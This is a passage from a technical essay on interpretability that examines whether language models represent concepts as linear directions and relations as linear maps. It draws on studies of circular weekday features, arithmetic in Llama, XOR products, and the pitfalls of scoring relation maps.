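The circle also shows that storage and relations can vary independently. If a network gave each day its own axis in seven dimensions, "next day" would still be linear, because a matrix can send each axis to the next. So we can't infer which kind of storage the network uses from the linearity of the relation. Relations can also differ in linearity under the same storage. On the circle, "next day" is linear, but swapping Monday and Tuesday while leaving the other days alone is not, because a linear map that fixes Wednesday and Thursday fixes the whole plane.

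In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features represented as circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude could be, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. To search for such features, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and grouped dictionary vectors with similar directions. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

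Engels and colleagues explain in a footnote that these features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including a spiral for numbers in several language models and a concentric arrangement for token position in a GRU, an older type of recurrent network. They take such cases as evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis, under which networks represent every feature they use as a direction.

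### Whether models rotate their circles

A network could store the days on a circle and never rotate it. Some small networks do use rotation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo P, where the count returns to 0 on reaching P. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles using the formulas

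cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

If β is fixed, as in the relation "three days later", cos(α + β) and sin(α + β) are both linear in cos α and sin α, and the coefficients form a rotation matrix. If β is also an input, the network must multiply features of one number by features of the other, which no single matrix can do. The computation that handles all the relations is therefore nonlinear, even though each relation is linear.

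Engels and colleagues tested larger models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also represents weekdays and months in circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a circular representation is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

They then edited the hidden state at the token for the starting day, moving its position on the circle to that of another day and replacing everything else in the state with an average over prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried positions all over the plane of the circle in Mistral 7B, and the results suggested that the model reads the day from the angle.

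These edits show that the models use the circle to identify the starting day. Because the edits are made at the starting day, they don't show what the later layers do with that information. Those layers might rotate the circle, or they might convert the day to a number and count. Engels and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they call the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

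Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same procedure for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Part of the evidence is the layer at which the answer appears. Feucht and colleagues looked for small subspaces of the hidden state that each carry one part of the problem, such as the starting month. Copying only that subspace from one prompt into another should make the model answer as if the month had changed. At the last token, copying the starting point or the offset worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward network in layer 18. Just after that network, it no longer worked cleanly, and the answer itself could be copied. If layer 18 worked by rotating the circle of months, we would expect to find a circle for the answer there, but no probe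 reliably found one at that token until layers 22 to 25.

They also transferred answers between tasks:

- Copying the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". For months, such transfers succeeded about as often as the model answers unedited prompts correctly. For all three cyclic tasks, the rate was at least 40%.
- Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, should make the model output 14. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, if we also count answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month.
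- Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers when copied into an addition prompt. At this stage, the model has therefore not yet reduced the sum to a month.

Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", the transfer recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases.

The sum itself is stored on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. It depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. Steering the answer by moving the sum around these circles also worked on months, weekdays and hours, although it required an edit ten times the natural size.

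Suppose we fit a relation map for "six months later" from the circle for the starting month to the later circle for the answer. A half-turn would fit perfectly, since it takes every month to the one opposite. The relation would be linear, and both months would be on circles, but the half-turn would not describe the steps the model takes. This is the clearest evidence that how a trained language model stores information can differ from how it computes with it. The evidence comes from one model and from questions that count forwards, and Feucht and colleagues don't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

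Other models transform curved features directly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a low-dimensional curve, and attention heads "twist" such curves to estimate the distance to the line's end. The model then arranges its estimates so that a linear boundary can separate cases where it should break the line from cases where it should not. A feature's geometry therefore doesn't determine whether a model will compute with it.

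### Seven points or a continuous ring

A rotation is defined on the whole circle, but the days of the week occupy only seven points on it. Engels and colleagues found signs that the points in between are also meaningful. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the days are better described as seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

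Moving the hidden state around the circle at an early layer changed the model's output little near each day and rapidly in between. The shift with time of day also replicated, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Modifiers unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

They then asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's state halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size along a time-of-day direction outside the circle's plane changed it by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other. As a sentence became less definite about which of two days it meant, its state moved towards the circle's centre, mostly staying in line with one of the two days, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between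 days either.

These results cover a concept with only seven values, so they may not extend to colour or other continuous quantities. Gupta and colleagues also caution that it is not yet clear how reliably low sensitivity identifies the states a model normally uses. If they are right, "next day" is linear because of how seven points are arranged, and there may be no meaningful in-between days for the rotation to act on.

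One of their findings supports the additive form of feature linearity. In natural text, the preceding words mostly shift all seven days by the same vector, without changing their arrangement or orientation. We would expect this if the hidden state were the sum of a context vector and a day vector, with the day vector confined to a plane instead of a line. However, the shift complicates the relation between successive days, because rotating the plane also rotates the context's contribution. A map that takes each day to the next day in the same context would have to compute the shift from the rest of the hidden state and correct for it.

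### Two linear features and their product

The third example tests whether feature linearity implies relational linearity. Consider statements such as "Chicago is in France" and "Chicago is not in France". Let a be 1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not", and let b be 1 if the city is in the country named and −1 otherwise. The statement is true when ab = 1. Suppose a network stores a and b on separate axes, so that the hidden state is (a, b), and the relation maps each statement to its truth value.

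Both features are linear in every sense: we can read them, change them separately and add them. But the relation is not affine. If the four combinations are equally common, the average squared error of the fit pa + qb + c to the product ab is

1 + p² + q² + c²

because a, b and ab all average to zero and are uncorrelated with one another. The error is smallest when p, q and c are all zero, so the best affine fit is the constant 0, which ignores the statement altogether. (A linear rule chosen for accuracy instead can still get three of the four combinations right, so even a score of 75% would not show that the relation is linear.)

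This example shows that linear features do not imply a linear relation, since it is consistent with every sense of feature linearity for a and b. If the network also stores ab on its own axis, the state becomes (a, b, ab), and the relation is linear because it only needs to read the third entry. Whether a real relation is linear therefore depends on which combinations of features the model has already computed and stored.

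### Whether language models store such combinations

The usual test case is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features, a and b, is true. If each feature is 1 when true and −1 when false, XOR is true when ab = −1, so a direction for XOR is a direction for ab with the sign reversed. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that models commonly have reading directions for the XOR of their input features.

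This seems puzzling, because it is hard to see what use a model would have for the XOR of two unrelated features. But such a direction can arise without the model computing XOR for its own sake. Suppose that the vector for a changes slightly with b, from v − δ when b = −1 to v + δ when b = 1. The state then contains

a(v + bδ) = av + abδ

and the product ab appears along δ. Computing "a and b" has a similar effect. If c is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, then ab = 4c − a − b − 1, so any model that stores a, b and c also makes ab linearly readable.

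A model can store only a limited number of products in this way. A state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 independent directions, and 90 features and their pairwise products would take up 4,095 of them. If products of three or more features are included, 12 features take up just as many. Models can fit more directions by letting them overlap, but the overlaps add noise.

Marks also argued that if XORs were this common, linear probes should generalise badly. Suppose we train a probe for a only on examples with b = −1. On these examples, −ab equals a, so both features predict the label equally well. If the probe weights them equally, its score is proportional to a − ab. When b = 1, this is zero for every example, so the score gives no information about a. In practice, however, probes often retain some accuracy on new kinds of data.

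A likely explanation is that models store the products more weakly than the features themselves. In the same example, suppose the state is (a, ab/2). The probe with the smallest weights that fits the training data gives a score of a when b = −1 and 0.6a when b = 1, so it still gets every example right. *Compressed Computation* found a similar imbalance in a toy network that computes "and" for its inputs. Reading a plain feature took weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 on four groups of neurons. Reading XOR took 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 on three of them, so the sum of the squared weights was almost six times as large. Training methods that penalise large weights therefore tend to favour the plain feature.

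Models may store a product more prominently when a task calls for it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examined models that track a sequence of rearrangements of three objects. Each rearrangement is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. If even is written as 1 and odd as −1, the parity of the whole sequence is the product of the individual parities. In one of the two types of model the paper describes, a linear probe at about the second layer could recover the parity of the overall result, but not which of the three rearrangements with that parity it was.

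There is also evidence that models do not store some products along a clear direction. On a task that depends on agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor compared linear probes with probes that also include one product of two linear readings. Across Pythia models of different sizes, adding the product raised AUROC, a measure of how well the scores separate two classes, by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points. If the models had stored the relevant product along a clear direction, the linear probes should have done about as well.

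Language models make some products linearly readable, including some with no obvious use, but not every product that would help with a task, so both extreme positions look wrong. A readable product may still be a by-product that the model never uses.

### What each implication needs

Defenders of the other two views can accept all three examples, because each implication holds once we add a premise.

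We can derive concept directions from a linear relation only if the property is linearly readable from the relation map's output. Applying the transposed map to that readout then gives a direction for reading the property from the subject's representation. The four entities don't meet this condition, because the sign of xy is no easier to read after the map than before it. The weekdays meet it because each day has a readout, so the argument gives a direction for each day, but not necessarily a single direction for all seven.

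Linear features give a linear relation only if the subject's state contains a linearly readable feature for each of the relation's objects. In the Chicago example, the state (a, b) determines the answer, but the answer is not linearly readable until ab is added to the state.

Someone who holds that the claims are independent can reply that the argument depends heavily on these premises. The first premise follows from the unembeddings only for single-token answers at the final layer. The second premise is more demanding, because it requires the earlier layers to have finished any non-linear computation before the point where we take the subject's state.

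A relation can therefore be non-linear from one layer and linear from a later one, even though the model and its answers are the same. If a model computes ab at layer 10, there will be no linear map from layer 9 to the truth of the statements about Chicago, but there may be one from layer 11. Valer and colleagues found that truth gradually becomes more readable, which would fit such a process, though other explanations are possible.

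## What a successful linear fit shows about each claim

Much of the evidence for both claims comes from studies that obtain a linear function of hidden states and report how often it gives the right answer. This evidence is weaker the more easily a function could reach the same score if the claim were false, which is often very easy in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Fits that any data would allow

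Suppose that n subjects have hidden states s₁, …, sₙ in d dimensions, and that these vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible only if n is at most d. Make the subjects the columns of a matrix S, and make any n objects we like the columns of a matrix O. Because the columns of S are independent, SᵀS has an inverse, and we can set

W = O(SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ

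Then WS = O, so W maps every subject exactly to the object we chose for it. The same construction works for a concept. If y lists one numerical label per subject, then the readout w = S(SᵀS)⁻¹y satisfies w · sᵢ = yᵢ for every subject.

This argument holds even if the objects or labels are false. We could shuffle the instruments among the musicians and still get a perfect fit. The largest relation Hernandez and colleagues collected has 994 facts, far fewer than GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. So for any one of their relations, if the subjects' states are linearly independent, some matrix reproduces every fact, and each shuffled version also has a matrix that reproduces it.

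Even when there are more subjects than dimensions, a linear readout can often fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels, because it only has to put each subject on the correct side of a cut-off rather than hit an exact number. By a standard counting formula, a linear readout with a constant can fit about 98% of all possible yes-or-no labellings of 8,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions. The training sets for the probes of Valer and colleagues were about this size or a little smaller, so a perfect score on the training sentences would mean almost nothing.

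The evidence therefore has to come from new subjects. If the instruments are shuffled among the musicians, a readout that is perfect on the musicians it was fitted on should do no better than chance on a new one.

### When a relational test is a concept probe

A good score on new subjects is evidence, but it may not be separate evidence for each claim. Suppose that a relation has a fixed list of k possible objects, whose unembeddings u₁, …, uₖ are linearly independent. Then, by elementary algebra, a relation map that ranks the right object first among the k exists exactly when there is a multi-class linear probe that picks the right object. Such a probe has a weight vector wⱼ and a constant cⱼ for each object, and picks the object with the highest wⱼ · s + cⱼ.

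In one direction, the transposed map already supplies the probe, with wⱼ = Wᵀuⱼ and cⱼ = uⱼ · b. For the other direction, make the unembeddings the rows of a matrix U and the probe's weight vectors the rows of a matrix P, and let c be the list of constants. Because the rows of U are independent, UUᵀ has an inverse, and we can set

W = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹P and b = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹c

Then UW = P and Ub = c, so the map reproduces all of the probe's scores.

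If the unembeddings are not independent, a linear map may be unable to reproduce a probe's predictions. Suppose that object space has one dimension and that the three unembeddings are −1, 0 and 1. If the map outputs x, the three scores are −x, 0 and x, so the middle object can tie for the highest score but never have it alone. With a probe whose scores are −s, 0.5 and s, the middle object wins whenever s is between −0.5 and 0.5. In practice, the unembeddings of a few answer words will normally be independent in a space with thousands of dimensions, but those of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens can't be.

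If scoring covers the whole vocabulary, the right object must also score higher than every token outside the list. The offset b alone can ensure this if some direction in object space raises the scores of all k objects equally, and by more than it raises the score of any other token. Adding a large enough multiple of that direction to b then places all k objects above the other tokens without changing the order within the list.

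For a question such as "What is the tense of the previous sentence?", the relational test and the concept test are the same test. Valer and colleagues trained an ordinary three-class linear classifier for tense on this question, except that they used the model's own answers as targets instead of human labels. A high score supports both feature linearity in the reading sense and relational linearity over three answers, but counting it separately for each claim would count the same result twice.

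The overlap extends to the standard dataset, from Hernandez and colleagues, in which at least 11 of the 47 relations have six or fewer distinct objects. For example, the 513 musicians in "plays the instrument" share only six instruments. Judged by the top token alone, a faithful map for this relation shows the same thing as a six-way probe for instruments.

### Answers that the fit has never seen

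Of the two tests, only the relation map can produce an answer that was absent from its training examples. A probe trained on six instruments has one weight vector for each, so it can't pick a seventh, such as the harp, however clearly the harpist's hidden state encodes it. A relation map outputs a vector in object space, which we can compare with the unembedding of any token. Hernandez and colleagues draw the same contrast between their maps and probing classifiers, which sort hidden states into a few classes.

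We would also learn more about concepts from a success on an unseen object than from a success on a familiar one. If a map fitted without any harpists takes a harpist to "harp", then Wᵀu("harp") is a reading direction for playing the harp that required no examples of the concept. A separately trained probe would need such examples.

No study of a pretrained language model seems to have held out objects deliberately. Such a study would exclude every subject with certain answers from the fitting, then test only on those subjects. For example, it could fit the map on landmarks in 70 of the dataset's 91 countries and test it on landmarks in the other 21. The methods of Mehri and Schütze and of Chanin and colleagues cannot be tested this way, because both need training subjects for every answer they test.

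In one-to-one relations, however, holding out a subject also holds out its object. The clearest case is the one-layer transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues, which memorised random subject-object pairs. Its linear readouts were almost perfect on held-out subjects, even though each relation's readout was fitted without those subjects' objects as targets, and the objects could not be guessed from the other pairs.

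Morphology provides a similar test in pretrained models. Xia and Kalita note that generalising to unseen objects would indicate a linear map from subjects to objects, and they tested only word pairs that they had not used to build the map. Since nearly every noun has its own plural, most of the correct answers in their test were new. The 90% they report for the matrix alone is therefore evidence for more than a list of probes. However, first-token scoring inflates the results for some of these relations, and they chose the best of several layers after scoring each one.

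When Ravfogel and colleagues probed pretrained models, they separated the training and test data by subject only, so some test answers had appeared in training and others may have been new. On Wikipedia facts that Llama-3.1-8B knows, accuracy was 0.86 for the languages a person speaks but 0.35 for place of birth. Birthplaces are far more varied than languages, so we would expect this gap if new answers were harder to predict. But a relation with more possible answers is also harder when all of them appeared in training, and we can't separate the two effects without separate scores for familiar and new answers.

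If we fit W by least squares and choose the smallest solution, or penalise large weights, every output is a weighted sum of the training objects' vectors. The map therefore cannot produce any part of a new object's vector that lies outside their span. This hardly matters in the small transformer, where thousands of objects easily span 128 dimensions. In GPT-J, however, a regression on eight country–capital pairs can produce outputs in at most eight of the 4,096 dimensions. This may partly explain why the eight-example regression of Hernandez and colleagues did worse than their derivative method, whose outputs are not limited in this way. A fitted map can also fail on new objects because it had too few training objects rather than because the relation is non-linear.

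### Few answers and unique answers

The number of subjects per object affects how a faithfulness score should be interpreted, even when the score comes from new subjects. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found only a weak association between this number and faithfulness (rank correlation 0.36, which could be chance). They also fitted a line predicting faithfulness from their entity lens score, which measures how prominent the answer is before the model receives a question. The number of subjects per object had a stronger association with this line's errors (rank correlation 0.60). Relations with many subjects per object tended to have higher faithfulness than the line predicted, and relations with few tended to have lower faithfulness.

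The gender of a name and the continent of a landmark are among the relations furthest above the line. Rohweder and colleagues explain that these relations have few possible answers, so the map can succeed by elimination even when the correct answer is not prominent in the subject's state. The score for gender, however, is only 0.53 (10 of 19 names), which is higher than the lens would predict but about what random guessing between two genders would achieve.

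The relations for a person's father, a person's mother and a company's chief executive fall furthest below the line. Each has hundreds of possible objects, and nearly every subject has a different one. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that this makes the relations so difficult that faithfulness stays near zero whatever the subject's state contains. This comparison with the GPT-J results of Hernandez and colleagues shows that other nearly one-to-one relations have much higher faithfulness.

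| Relation | Facts | Distinct objects | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| country → largest city | 24 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| country → capital city | 24 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| lead singer → band | 21 | 21 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| superhero → person | 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Pokémon → evolution | 44 | 44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| person → mother | 994 | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
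| person → father | 991 | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| company → CEO | 298 | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

So a relation doesn't fail just because its answers are nearly unique. The size of the answer list doesn't explain the whole pattern either, since the maps do worse on 44 Pokémon than on 100 superheroes. The relations at the top of the table also involve countries and bands that probably appear very often in a model's training data, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of a short list from that of familiar subjects.

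### What the first token hides

The usual scoring checks only an object's first token, which in effect replaces the relation with a simpler one. Rohweder and colleagues calculated the percentage of each relation's distinct objects that have the same first token as another object. It exceeds 25% in 6 of the 47 relations, and is 61% for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities.

For the university relation, a map that always output "University" would match OLMo-3-7B's answer for 54 of the 91 people, a faithfulness of 0.59. The relation map's reported faithfulness is the same. The relation map may not be giving a constant output, but its score is no reason to think it uses any information about where a person studied.

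High scores meant even less for dates. When Rohweder and colleagues first scored the birth and election years of US presidents, both relations had a perfect faithfulness of 1.000. The tokenizer had split each year into a bare space followed by digits, so the perfect score showed only that the map and the model both began with a space. Once they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. With the uncorrected scores, the correlation between the entity lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. Hernandez and colleagues had a similar problem with LLaMA-13B, which splits years into single digits. Every presidential birth year then begins with "1", so they left both relations out for that model.

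The tokenization of a subject's name can also lower scores. For "Rolf Thommessen", whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top output of the entity lens is a fragment of "whistleblower". Rohweder and colleagues trace this to the Norwegian law firm Thommessen, known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gives "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. If the hidden state at the last token represents the wrong person, a map can fail on that subject even if the relation is perfectly linear.

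Ravfogel and colleagues give a rough idea of how large tokenization effects can be. They trained a small one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences of real-world facts until it had memorised nearly all of them. Each word was one token, so many names took several. Linear readouts from the input embeddings gave the right first token for 71% of new subjects. In a similar experiment where each entity, such as a person or place, had a single token, the figure was above 97%.

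Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete objects and checking which entity a model associates with each name. They did not test either remedy.

### Scores that include the reference subjects

The OLMo-3-7B scores have a further weakness. Rohweder and colleagues scored every subject in each relation, including eight whose answers stand in the prompt as examples and eight reference subjects from which they estimated the map. The reference subjects have a built-in advantage. For a subject s, the map's output is the average over the references sᵢ of

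F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)

If s is one of the references, then s − sᵢ is zero in one of the eight terms, and that term exactly equals the model's output for s.

The 16 subjects used as examples or references barely affect the score in a relation with hundreds of facts, but they are most of the data in the smallest relations. The 87.5% for capital cities means that the map was right for 21 of 24 countries. Only eight of those countries were neither examples nor references, and if the map was right for all 16 others, it was right for just five of the eight. For lead singers, 86% is 18 of 21, and only five singers were neither examples nor references, so the map could have been right for as few as two of them.

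Rohweder and colleagues also tuned on the same subjects they used for scoring. For each relation, they tried six layers and six values of β and kept the best of the 36 combinations. If every combination had a true success rate of 75% and their errors were independent, the best of the 36 would get about 22 of 24 subjects right on average, or 92%. Neighbouring layers and values of β produce many of the same errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Rohweder and colleagues describe the scores as in-sample estimates that don't establish performance on a separate test set.

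### What each claim needs

A good score can support either claim, but the controls have different purposes in the two cases.

| Control | For a concept direction | For a relation map |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out subjects | Rule out a readout that merely fits its training labels | Rule out a matrix that merely fits its training pairs |
| Held-out objects | Do not apply to a single yes-or-no property; new kinds of example are the nearest equivalent | Show that the map is more than a set of probes, one per answer |
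| Majority baseline | Always give the more common label | Always give the model's most common first token for the relation |
| Translation baseline | Test whether one added vector takes each subject to its object | Test whether the matrix contributes anything |
| Intervention | Add the vector; check that the property changes and others do not | Invert the map; check that the object changes and the subject's other facts do not |

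The majority baseline, which always guesses the most common answer, is stricter than random guessing among the possible answers when some answers are more common than others. If nine in ten people in a test speak French and the rest speak German, a random guess is right half the time, but "French" is right 90% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues compare their maps with random guessing, the easier baseline to beat.

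A successful linear fit is evidence for something close to a writing direction, a single vector that takes each subject to its object, only if translation does as well as the full map. In Xia and Kalita's experiments, the matrix did well on morphology but translation failed, so the results don't support a single "plural" vector. They aren't evidence against one either, because the test compared states from different layers, and singular and plural nouns could still differ by a constant vector within one layer.

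Researchers who intervene on a model should test whether it uses the information that a fit extracts, and also measure what else the intervention changes. Ravfogel and colleagues scored edits to their small transformer with √(AC), where A is the rate at which an edit changed the chosen answer and C is the rate at which the answers for other relations stayed the same. An edit that always changed the chosen answer but preserved the others only a quarter of the time would score √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, but it would be a complete success by the causality test of Hernandez and colleagues.

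A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because an edit can fail at a layer where the relation map is accurate. Hernandez and colleagues edit only the state at the subject's last token, after a chosen layer. The states from earlier layers still contain information about the original subject, and attention can carry it forward to the answer. The later the edit, the more of this information attention has already carried forward.

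For capital cities in GPT-J, the evidence meets most of the requirements for a relation map. The test countries and their capitals were both new to the map, a constant answer could be right for at most one country, and translation did worse on factual relations as a group. The edits succeeded 99% of the time. The evidence lacks a systematic check that editing a country's capital leaves its language, currency and continent unchanged.

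## Why evidence for one claim is cited for the other

Early work on the two claims described a relation either as a matrix that acts on vectors or as the difference between two vectors. The second description is easy to turn into a claim about concepts, and much of the later confusion began this way.

### Matrices and differences

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a small neural network on the family trees of two families, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relation such as "aunt", it had to name the right relative. Some of its hidden units came to represent nationality and generation, although neither was given in the training data. In 2001, Paccanaro and Hinton introduced a model in which, as Marconato and colleagues summarise it, each entity is a vector, each relation is a matrix, and multiplying the two gives the vector of the related entity. They trained the vectors and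 matrices to behave this way, so linearity was part of the design. It became an empirical finding when Hernandez and colleagues found such maps in language models that nobody had trained to have them.

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that king − man + woman lies close to queen in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model. Nobody had designed the vectors to do this. Analogy tests measure how often such arithmetic gives the right word. To find the word that is to "king" as "woman" is to "man", for example, the test picks the word whose vector points most nearly in the direction of woman − man + king. Scores vary a great deal with the relations tested. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set.

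Mikolov and colleagues measured relations between words, but later papers cite their work for claims about concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which builds vectors for 1,036 concepts, identifies their word arithmetic as the origin of the idea that models represent attributes as directions. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites the same work, alongside Park and colleagues, for the claim that many concepts are approximately linear directions in a model's activation space. This connection is reasonable for a concept like gender.

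### When a relation is a direction

Suppose that "female counterpart of" is a translation, so that o = s + b for every pair. The difference between "woman" and "man" is then the same vector b as the difference between "queen" and "king". This shared difference supports relational linearity because o = s + b is an affine map with the identity matrix for W. It also supports feature linearity because adding b to a male word gives the female word and preserves whatever else distinguishes "king" from "man", which makes b a writing direction.

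Even here, b need not be a reading direction for the words. If "man" is at 0 on a line, "woman" at 1, "king" at 5 and "queen" at 6, adding 1 to a male word gives its female counterpart. But no cut-off separates the female words from the male ones, because "king" lies between "woman" and "queen".

Park and colleagues derive a reading direction γ from differences between the unembeddings of paired output words, such as "queen" minus "king". The dot product of γ with a text's hidden state indicates whether the model is more likely to output the female word or the male word next. So γ classifies the text that precedes these words, and it may fail to classify the words "king" and "queen" themselves.

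This construction turns a relation between words into a feature of a text. Park and colleagues took most of their concepts from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which also supplied the relations for Xia and Kalita's maps. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues found directions in LLaMA-2 for concepts including gender, plurality, translation between languages and the relation of a country to its capital. They did not find a direction for the relation between wholes and their parts.

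The two claims use "capital of" in different senses. The relation maps France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, while the feature is whether the model expects a capital or a country next. For example, "Paris" should be more likely than "France" after "The mayor of". If the vector from "France" to "Paris" were exactly parallel to the vector from "Japan" to "Tokyo", any text that made "Paris" more likely than "France" would also make "Tokyo" more likely than "Japan".

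The resulting direction doesn't record which capital belongs to which country. If we estimate γ by averaging the differences, we get the mean of the capitals' vectors minus the mean of the countries' vectors, so shuffling the capitals among the countries leaves the estimate unchanged. The pairing affects only how far the individual differences scatter around that average. A relation map for capitals, however, has to send each country to its own capital.

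The definition also lets the differences vary in length. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which adapts it, requires only that they be positive multiples of one vector. This condition is weaker than requiring a translation, and it doesn't even guarantee that an affine map fits the pairs. Suppose three countries are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and their capitals are at (0, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 1). The differences all point straight up, so they are positive multiples of one vector. But the second country is halfway between the other two, and affine maps preserve midpoints, so an affine map that fits the other two pairs would put the second capital at (1, 1), not (1, 4).

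Later methods keep the subtraction but drop the word pairs. Nguyen and Leng subtract the hidden states of contrasting prompts, such as a truthful and an untruthful one, then scale each difference to a standard length and add the results. *From Stories to Features* uses pairs of stories, one for a concept and one for its opposite. These methods come from word analogies, but they no longer test a relation between a subject and an object.

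### Many subjects with one object

"King" and "man" have different female counterparts, but musicians can share an instrument, as Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong both played the trumpet. A translation can take the two men to exactly the same vector only if their own vectors are identical. Allowing a small error doesn't help much, because if both results lie within ε of the trumpet's vector, the men's vectors lie within 2ε of each other. The network would then have to encode every difference it stores between them, including their birthplaces, within that distance.

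A matrix avoids this problem because it can discard the differences between the two men.

A translation can still pass the looser test of matching the top token. Let u₁ and u₂ be the unembeddings of "trumpet" and "guitar". After a translation, the trumpet's score exceeds the guitar's by

(u₁ − u₂) · s + (u₁ − u₂) · b

The second term is the same for every musician, so the first has to separate trumpeters from guitarists. The subject's vector must therefore already lean towards the right token in the coordinates that the model uses for its output. A matrix can convert information about the instrument from some other direction into those coordinates, which may be why the maps of Hernandez and colleagues outperform translation in every category of relation.

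Adding a fixed vector b also cannot represent a symmetric relation between words with different vectors. If hot + b = cold and cold + b = hot in one space of word vectors, then 2b = 0, so b is zero and the two words have the same vector. A matrix can represent the relation because it can map each vector to the other.

A word analogy supports a concept direction because its map is a translation, meaning it adds the same vector to every input. Knowing only that a map is linear or affine is not enough to support one. Most published relation maps include a matrix that contributes substantially to their output, so their success doesn't show that the relation has a single direction.

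### What "linear representation" covers

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis" up to December 2025, 447 of them published in 2025. They define a feature broadly, as "any concept or relation" that researchers try to measure or manipulate. Their formal definition covers both concepts and relations because the target of a linear readout can be a label, a number or a whole vector. This is consistent, but it groups very different measurements together. For example, their list of evidence includes the relation between a country and its capital both as a direction among LLaMA-2's unembeddings and as an affine map from the subject's state in GPT-J and OLMo. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

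In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe linear representations as "linear transforms, directions in space", and then measure affine relation maps. Their poster, *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs’ hidden representations* (2025), also presents the king–queen analogy and relation maps as two examples of linear structure.

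Merullo and colleagues studied how often a subject and its object must occur together in the training text before a relation map works. They built maps for 25 factual relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, using the derivative method with eight examples per relation. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are "Antarctica". For the OLMo models, they searched the sequences used in training, about two trillion tokens, and repeated the measurements at eight points during training. For GPT-J, they counted documents that contain both terms. They mainly measured causality, because faithfulness can look high when a model gives the same answer to nearly everything, as early checkpoints often do.

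Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together, and less strongly with how often either occurred alone (0.66 for subjects and 0.59 for objects). According to the poster, mean causality exceeded 0.9 when the average number of joint occurrences was above 1,097 for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B, although the paper's abstract swaps the GPT-J and OLMo-7B figures. Relations above the threshold did well even early in training, so the pattern isn't just a result of longer training producing better maps.

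The quality of a map can also help estimate how often terms appear in the training data. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression to OLMo's maps and used it to estimate how often particular objects appear in GPT-J's training text. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, versus 42% for a regression that used the model's log probabilities and task accuracy. Estimates of how often subjects and objects occur together were harder to improve, partly because guessing the average already worked well.

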